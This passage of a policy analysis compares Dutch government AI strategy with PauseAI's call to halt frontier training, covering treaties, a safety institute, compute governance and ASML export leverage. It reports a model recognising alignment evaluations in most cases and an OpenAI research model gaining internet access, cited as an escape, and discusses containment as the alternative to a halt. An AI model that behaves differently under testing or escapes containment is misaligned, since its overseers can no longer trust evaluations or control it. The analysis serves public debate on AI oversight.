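- to increase Dutch and European sovereignty over AI, which includes securing access to the most advanced models;
- to ensure that people use AI responsibly and safely.

The cabinet seeks agreements on the safe development of AI, and it chairs UN talks on autonomous weapons until the end of 2026. But none of the strategy's twelve action lines proposes a limit on training. The risks ministers list include misuse, errors, unpredictable behaviour, the concentration of power in a few companies and data centres' energy use.

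According to the cabinet's strategy, AI develops structurally faster than states can agree on its responsible use, and the many international forums that try are fragmented. PauseAI could have made some of the same diagnosis, but it would slow the technology down to give diplomacy time. The cabinet instead decided to concentrate on a few coalitions with like-minded countries and to look critically at whether each new multilateral initiative adds anything. Less than three months later, Jetten signed a text that asks UN members to explore a new international institution for frontier AI. The strategy neither rules that out nor prepares for it.

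The cabinet is open to treaties on AI. It promotes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which it calls the first legally binding international agreement of its kind, and wants as many countries as possible to join. The Netherlands will chair the Council of Europe in 2027 and can use the position to recruit them. The convention obliges states to protect people's rights against the risks of AI, but it does not limit how powerful a model may be.

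### Securing access to frontier models

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after an export-control decision by the American government. Nobody had warned the Dutch cabinet. When members of the House asked about it, Aerdts confirmed that Dutch and other European users, like all other users, had lost access because of a purely American decision. She acknowledged that no European company offered a model of comparable quality.

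Aerdts played down the immediate damage when she replied on 31 August. The restrictions had ended by then, and companies still had enough good alternatives. Openly available models were coming close to the best closed ones, and much of what a system can do depends on the software around the model. This is reassuring for a government that worries about access, but it would be bad news for one that wanted to control frontier AI, because anyone can copy and run an open model.

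Klos and Dassen (2026) submitted a motion in the House four days after the shutdown. They argued that the availability of this strategic technology should not depend on unilateral decisions by countries outside Europe. They asked the cabinet to take the lead, with European partners, in improving the conditions for developing leading frontier models, including computing power, research and talent. Laurens Dassen leads Volt, a pro-European party, and is also one of the House's most active advocates of AI safety. For him, pro-European politics and AI safety go together. In PauseAI's terms, however, Klos and Dassen were asking for more frontier training in more places.

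France and Germany are working with the European Commission on a public-private organisation that would develop AI systems that can compete with the most advanced ones. Aerdts told the House that the Netherlands had expressed conditional interest in taking part. A country that invests in such a project has a reason to want training to continue, because a global pause would halt the project.

So far the investment is small. In March the cabinet told the House that its budget had no room for the financial commitment needed to bid for a European AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre, and in August Aerdts still preferred to leave the financing to the market. The cabinet's latest general policy of 6 November, *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (Dutch government, 2026), did not change this much. Dassen called it a "toothless tiger". According to *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks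 partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026), the only sum in the plan is €120 million for a European AI project, which the cabinet had already set aside in September. That is about a thousandth of the private investment announced in France around the 2025 summit.

In the November vision, the cabinet also says it wants to work with "middle powers" such as Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, while keeping relations with the United States and China stable. It wants enough knowledge and capacity of its own to keep access to crucial technology and make its own choices, as IO+'s *Kabinet kiest eigen AI-koers met 120 miljoen euro* (2026) explains, but it does not seek full independence. The cabinet accepts that some things are technically possible but socially undesirable, and it will ask citizens in 2027 and 2028 what limits they think AI should have. It relies on the AI Act for legal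 limits.

### Compute governance and a safety institute

Two plans in the international strategy could matter to PauseAI even though the cabinet adopted them for other reasons.

The first is in action line 2.4, on the risks of strategic AI capabilities. The cabinet says that, alongside export controls and foreign investment screening, it is exploring further international governance with like-minded countries, aimed at the responsible use and oversight of powerful AI infrastructure. It gives the example of compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres used to train and run it. PauseAI's treaty would rely on the same kind of oversight to detect secret training runs, but the cabinet's stated purpose is the narrower one of limiting the risks of misuse and escalation. The cabinet names no countries and sets no deadline, and it will report to the House on the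 whole strategy only once every two years.

Members of the House cited estimates that Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the United States about 80%. Aerdts traced these figures to 2025 work by the research institute Epoch AI and had no newer ones. If they are roughly right, European oversight would miss most frontier training runs even if it covered every data centre on the continent.

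Under the second plan, in action line 3.3, the Netherlands will seek to join the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which national institutes work together on testing advanced AI. The cabinet also promised to study whether, given the bodies that already advise it, a Dutch AI safety institute would be desirable and feasible.

Jetten was more enthusiastic. Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026) reported that he responded favourably when Dassen proposed an AI safety institute on 17 September 2026. He preferred to set it up with France, Britain and Germany, which already have their own. He also wanted to discuss much stricter guardrails for AI with like-minded countries at the UN the following week, where the Call for Control appeared.

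The Dutch state now largely lacks the ability to judge for itself how dangerous a frontier model is, and an institute would give it that ability. Mandatory tests are of little use if only the developer can interpret the results, and a government that considered a pause would need the same expertise to decide when to end it. But an institute could spend years evaluating ever more powerful systems without anyone having the authority to halt one.

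By November, despite Jetten's support, the cabinet was still exploring whether to create an institute modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its vision. IO+ described the institute's task as spotting new risks such as cyberattacks and disinformation in time, which again puts misuse first. Gore-Langton reported that an advisory report on the institute was due in December.

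## Where the two sides part: halting training, a treaty and ASML

The Dutch cabinet wants to know more about frontier models, and the prime minister has asked for mandatory tests and for UN members to explore an international institution. PauseAI also wants tests and an institution. The two sides disagree about whether training a model should require permission, how useful a treaty would be if the strongest countries stayed out of it, and how the Netherlands should use its power over the chip industry.

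### Permission before training or tests before release

When a House committee asked in June 2026 where the cabinet would draw the line, Aerdts replied that the AI Act prohibits certain AI systems but sets no limit beyond which it forbids AI development. She said the cabinet's general approach is to follow developments closely and adjust policy as the effects appear, rather than plan for one scenario, because nobody can foresee exactly how AI will change the economy, work and education. She also noted that the EU can change the Act's risk categories later.

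PauseAI draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Adjusting as the effects appear works if they come gradually, as Aerdts expects, and if people can still reverse the bad ones, but not if a system's makers can no longer correct it. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a government would get a warning it could act on before that happened.

Tests before release should give that warning. PauseAI would allow deployment only if a model shows no dangerous capabilities, but it argues that evaluations alone are not enough and also wants oversight during training. It has a point. Tests can show that a model is capable of dangerous behaviour, but when they provoke none, the testers may have tried the wrong things or the model may have recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release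 version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A clean result from such a model is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Testing before release can also come too late. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had not released that model, so a duty to test before release would not have prevented the incident. After the earlier break-out by OpenAI's models, Nicolaï also asked the cabinet, in *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (2026), which Dutch and European authorities could detect and immediately end such a danger when no hostile person is behind it.

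Stricter containment remains an alternative to a halt. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a law could require every developer to do the same. Nobody knows whether these measures will contain much more capable models. OpenAI's eleven-day pause shows that a developer can stop voluntarily, but OpenAI chose when to resume and its competitors were free to continue, so the pause is weak evidence about whether a worldwide halt could last for years.

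The arguments that a halt would cost too much and that nobody could enforce it are inferences from Dutch policy. Aerdts made neither in her reply. The cabinet wants the Netherlands to lead in responsible AI innovation, expects AI to raise productivity and is investing in an "AI factory" in Groningen. A long halt would make all of this harder or less valuable. On enforcement, a point Aerdts (2026) made about cyberattacks in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* is also relevant. She wrote on 30 June that the gap between frontier models and less advanced ones may be smaller than the news about big launches suggests. If weaker models already pose much of the danger, stopping the largest training runs would remove only part of it. PauseAI could answer that its halt is meant for future systems, and that today's hacking tools are a separate problem.

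PauseAI itself warns that a pause can backfire if governments implement it badly. A halt that bound only the more careful developers would let the others take the lead. If training stopped while factories kept making chips, computing power would build up, and a developer could make a sudden leap when the halt ended.

If developers keep much stronger models contained during training, and test results predict how those models behave after release, the cabinet's approach will look sufficient. Another escape, this time from a system without an internet connection, would strongly support PauseAI's case. The Dutch state is in a poor position to judge. In the same letter, Aerdts wrote that the real impact of models such as Anthropic's Mythos was impossible to establish because the technical details were not public.

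### A treaty without the United States and China

PauseAI does not expect any country to give up its competitive position for long while others go on training. The Existential Risk Observatory proposes a milder treaty, under which development above a threshold of computing power would require strict oversight and an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. This treaty faces the same difficulty, because the Observatory writes that it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined. The Netherlands already wants to join a network of institutes that test advanced AI together. That network could supply some of the expertise for such a treaty, but it has no authority to halt development.

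The cabinet would rather work through a few coalitions of like-minded countries, because it finds the existing forums too fragmented. It would also rather build more AI in Europe. Aerdts justified this in June by writing that nobody should be able to put the Netherlands and the EU under pressure through their access to AI. In its November vision, the Dutch government added that today's choices determine how much influence the country keeps over the technology's development. PauseAI would object that a European frontier laboratory is one more competitor in the race.

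Jetten signed the Call for Control although neither the United States nor China had, which suggests that he sees some use in starting on a treaty without them. Aerdts also denied that dependence on American companies prevents the Netherlands and the EU from regulating AI, and cited the AI Act as proof. The EU can regulate what companies sell in Europe, but not what an American company trains in the United States.

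A coalition of smaller countries can also have aims unrelated to restraint. *AI Diplomacy for a Multipolar World* (Heijmans, Högklint and Gomes, 2026), a policy brief from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, recommends partnerships in which Europe would offer countries such as Indonesia, South Africa, India and Brazil training, auditing methods and alternatives to American and Chinese models. This would give the partners more choice of AI and perhaps better rules for using it, but the most powerful training runs would continue elsewhere.

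Laurens Dassen, the leader of Volt, has taken a position between PauseAI and the cabinet. He set it out in an initiative note, a policy paper that a single member of the House submits for debate. He published the note on 18 June 2026 and formally submitted it a week later with a covering letter (Dassen, *Geleidende brief*, 2026). The note makes seventeen proposals, ranging from a tax on companies that replace staff with AI to Dutch participation in a European AI gigafactory, and two of them concern a treaty.

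In *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, Dassen asks the cabinet to start with a coalition of middle-sized countries that agree on what developers may and may not build. He thinks these countries are a good starting point because they are not taking part in the race but have an interest in keeping AI within limits. Companies could not make or sell banned technology in any member country. The members would then use their cooperation to bring in the United States and China. Ideally this would lead to a worldwide treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the EU taking the lead and international supervision to prevent further development of the most dangerous forms of AI.

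Dassen goes further than the cabinet because his limits would cover the development of AI as well as its use. His treaty proposal is less strict than PauseAI's demands because it includes neither a limit in FLOP nor a halt to training while countries negotiate.

The history of the nuclear treaty partly supports him. It entered into force in 1970 without China and France, which both joined in 1992, so a treaty can start without some of the great powers and add them later. But the United States and the Soviet Union were in it from the start, and it let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI treaty modelled on it would restrain the latecomers but let the leaders, who worry PauseAI most, continue training.

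Dassen's plan also has conflicting aims. He relies on middle-sized countries because they are not in the AI race, but he wants the Netherlands to help pay for European computing power, and in June he co-signed a motion for better conditions to develop frontier models. If Europe succeeded, it would have its own lead to protect.

Dassen's other treaty proposal is about verification, because he argues that states will limit their own AI only if they can check that others do the same. Registers would show where advanced chips are and who controls them, and export rules could attach conditions to their sale. Sensors in data centres, or security functions inside the chips, could reveal whether somebody was using a large cluster for undeclared work. He wants the government to start a research programme on this with ASML, and says the market could be worth several hundred billion euros. PauseAI lists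 many of the same methods, but Dassen gives the Netherlands a commercial reason to develop them. He expects results only in the longer run. The security functions have yet to be designed, so chips already in use will not have them.

Dassen complained that the House paid too little attention to AI. By his count, 40 of its AI motions up to mid-May 2026 were mainly about opportunities. Another 29 expressed concern, and only eight of those asked for regulation. He raised AI again in the general political debate on 16 September. The leader of the CDA, a coalition party, backed his call to look seriously at new rules, according to Nieuws.nl's *Dassen krijgt bij Bontenbal steun voor regels voor AI* (2026). Jetten responded favourably to his idea of a safety institute the next day. EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) was therefore too harsh in reporting that politicians in The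 Hague had waved his concerns away.

The cabinet formally answered Dassen's note on 25 September in its *Reactie op de initiatiefnota* (2026). It agreed that AI's impact on the economy and society would only grow, and wanted to use the opportunities while keeping control of the effects, much as Aerdts had told the House in June. The cabinet and Dassen are closer on verification, which the Call for Control also mentions, than the reply's general language suggests.

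They have disagreed more openly about urgency. Dassen wanted European leaders to hold a special summit on AI that summer. Aerdts saw no need for one, because EU governments already discussed AI regularly and three AI summits were due in the autumn. In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Dassen*, Dassen (2026) called this an inaccurate reading of events and asked the cabinet to press António Costa, the president of the European Council, for an extra summit.

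The best evidence for starting a treaty with smaller countries would be a great power that joined an agreement because those countries had made staying out worse than joining. The EU can threaten to close its market of 450 million consumers, which would hurt companies that sell there but would not stop them from training models elsewhere. The Netherlands also has leverage through ASML.

### ASML as leverage

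At its Amsterdam protest on 13 December 2025, PauseAI demanded that the Dutch government and ASML supply only customers that:

- have signed a binding agreement to observe a moratorium on superintelligence;
- let an independent commission check that they keep to it;
- impose both conditions on the businesses they sell to.

PauseAI says this would preserve beneficial AI, including medical research and climate modelling.

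The third condition is essential because ASML does not sell to AI developers. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which no other company makes, go to chip manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. These manufacturers make chips for designers such as Nvidia. The chips go into servers, which cloud companies and AI developers install in the data centres used for training runs. If each company has to require the same of its customers, the obligation eventually reaches the developer. If a company refuses, its supplier has to stop deliveries, or the obligation will not reach the developer.

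If the manufacturers all refused and ASML stopped selling them machines, they would keep printing chips with the machines they have, so the world's stock of AI chips would still grow, though more slowly than planned. If ASML also withheld maintenance and spare parts, output would fall as machines broke down. PauseAI's demand mentions only supply, but the movement also says ASML has built remote shutdown into its machines.

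Even if every EUV machine stopped, developers would still have the chips already delivered. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in training. A run at PauseAI's limit would therefore take:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 290,000 chip-days

Ten thousand of these chips would finish it in 29 days, and the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands of comparable or better ones. Controlling EUV machines can slow the growth of the largest training runs over years but cannot stop a run that starts next month.

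It also does not cover chips made with older machines. Nvidia's A100, on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, was made without EUV, so Dassen's claim that no advanced AI chip can exist without EUV is true only of the newer generations.

PauseAI points out that ASML already blocks exports to China and Russia for reasons of national security. This is a real precedent, but it is narrower than PauseAI's demand. ASML's most advanced machines have been off limits to China since 2019 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). The Dutch government enforces such limits with export licences under the EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The regulation lets a member state, for reasons of public security, require a national licence for goods that are not on the EU's common list. The Netherlands used this power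 in 2023 for some of ASML's less advanced machines. In *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, Dassen and Klever (2024) discussed press reports of a further change that brought the Dutch rules into line with American ones.

These export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from particular countries and military users. PauseAI's condition would apply to everyone, including manufacturers in friendly countries, and would depend on what their customers' customers train. To use the existing power for this, a minister would have to show a threat to public security, but the Dutch services' 2024 assessment rated the chance of AI gaining control over people as very small. This obstacle is an inference from the rules, and a new assessment could weaken it. Export licences also do not normally cover deliveries within the EU, such as those to Intel's factory in Ireland.

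In 2026 the cabinet has worked to prevent further restrictions on ASML. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, travelled to Washington in June to argue against the MATCH Act, a bill that would let the United States block ASML from selling and servicing less advanced machines in China. Gore-Langton reports that these machines account for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue for the year. Sjoerdsma's stated objection was that export control works best when countries cooperate out of conviction, according to Drimble's *Sjoerdsma hekelt plannen VS voor nieuwe exportbeperkingen ASML* (2026).

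The House agrees with him. After a motion with broad support, it took the unusual step of asking the American Congress in writing not to pass the bill in its current form, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) reported on 3 December. The members warned that the legislation would replace partnership with coercion. If a threat to a fifth of ASML's revenue provokes this reaction, a condition on every sale would presumably meet much stronger resistance. Sjoerdsma's principle leaves room for a control that the Netherlands and its allies all believe in, but PauseAI would first have to convince them.

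On Tuesday 23 June 2026, during the same visit, Sjoerdsma signed the Netherlands up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. The Dutch government (2026) gave the date as 23 July, which must be a mistake, because Gore-Langton had reported the signing by 24 June. Gore-Langton also reported that the European Commission joined on the same day, whereas the government wrote that the Commission intended to sign soon.

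The Dutch cabinet has joined the Pax Silica alliance to make the supply of chip machines more secure. It also expects the alliance to strengthen economic security, protect the country's leading role in chips and bring in more financing for AI. PauseAI wants to make the supply of these machines conditional so that less frontier AI gets built. Pax Silica is also a poor starting point for a treaty that needs China. But its members include Japan and South Korea, which are important to chip production, and a moratorium condition would need the cooperation of such countries to work.

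How much pressure the Netherlands could exert depends on how long chipmakers can run EUV machines without ASML's help and how soon a competitor can build similar ones. It also depends on whether inspectors can trace a chip from the factory to a particular training run, which Dassen's proposed research with ASML could help establish.
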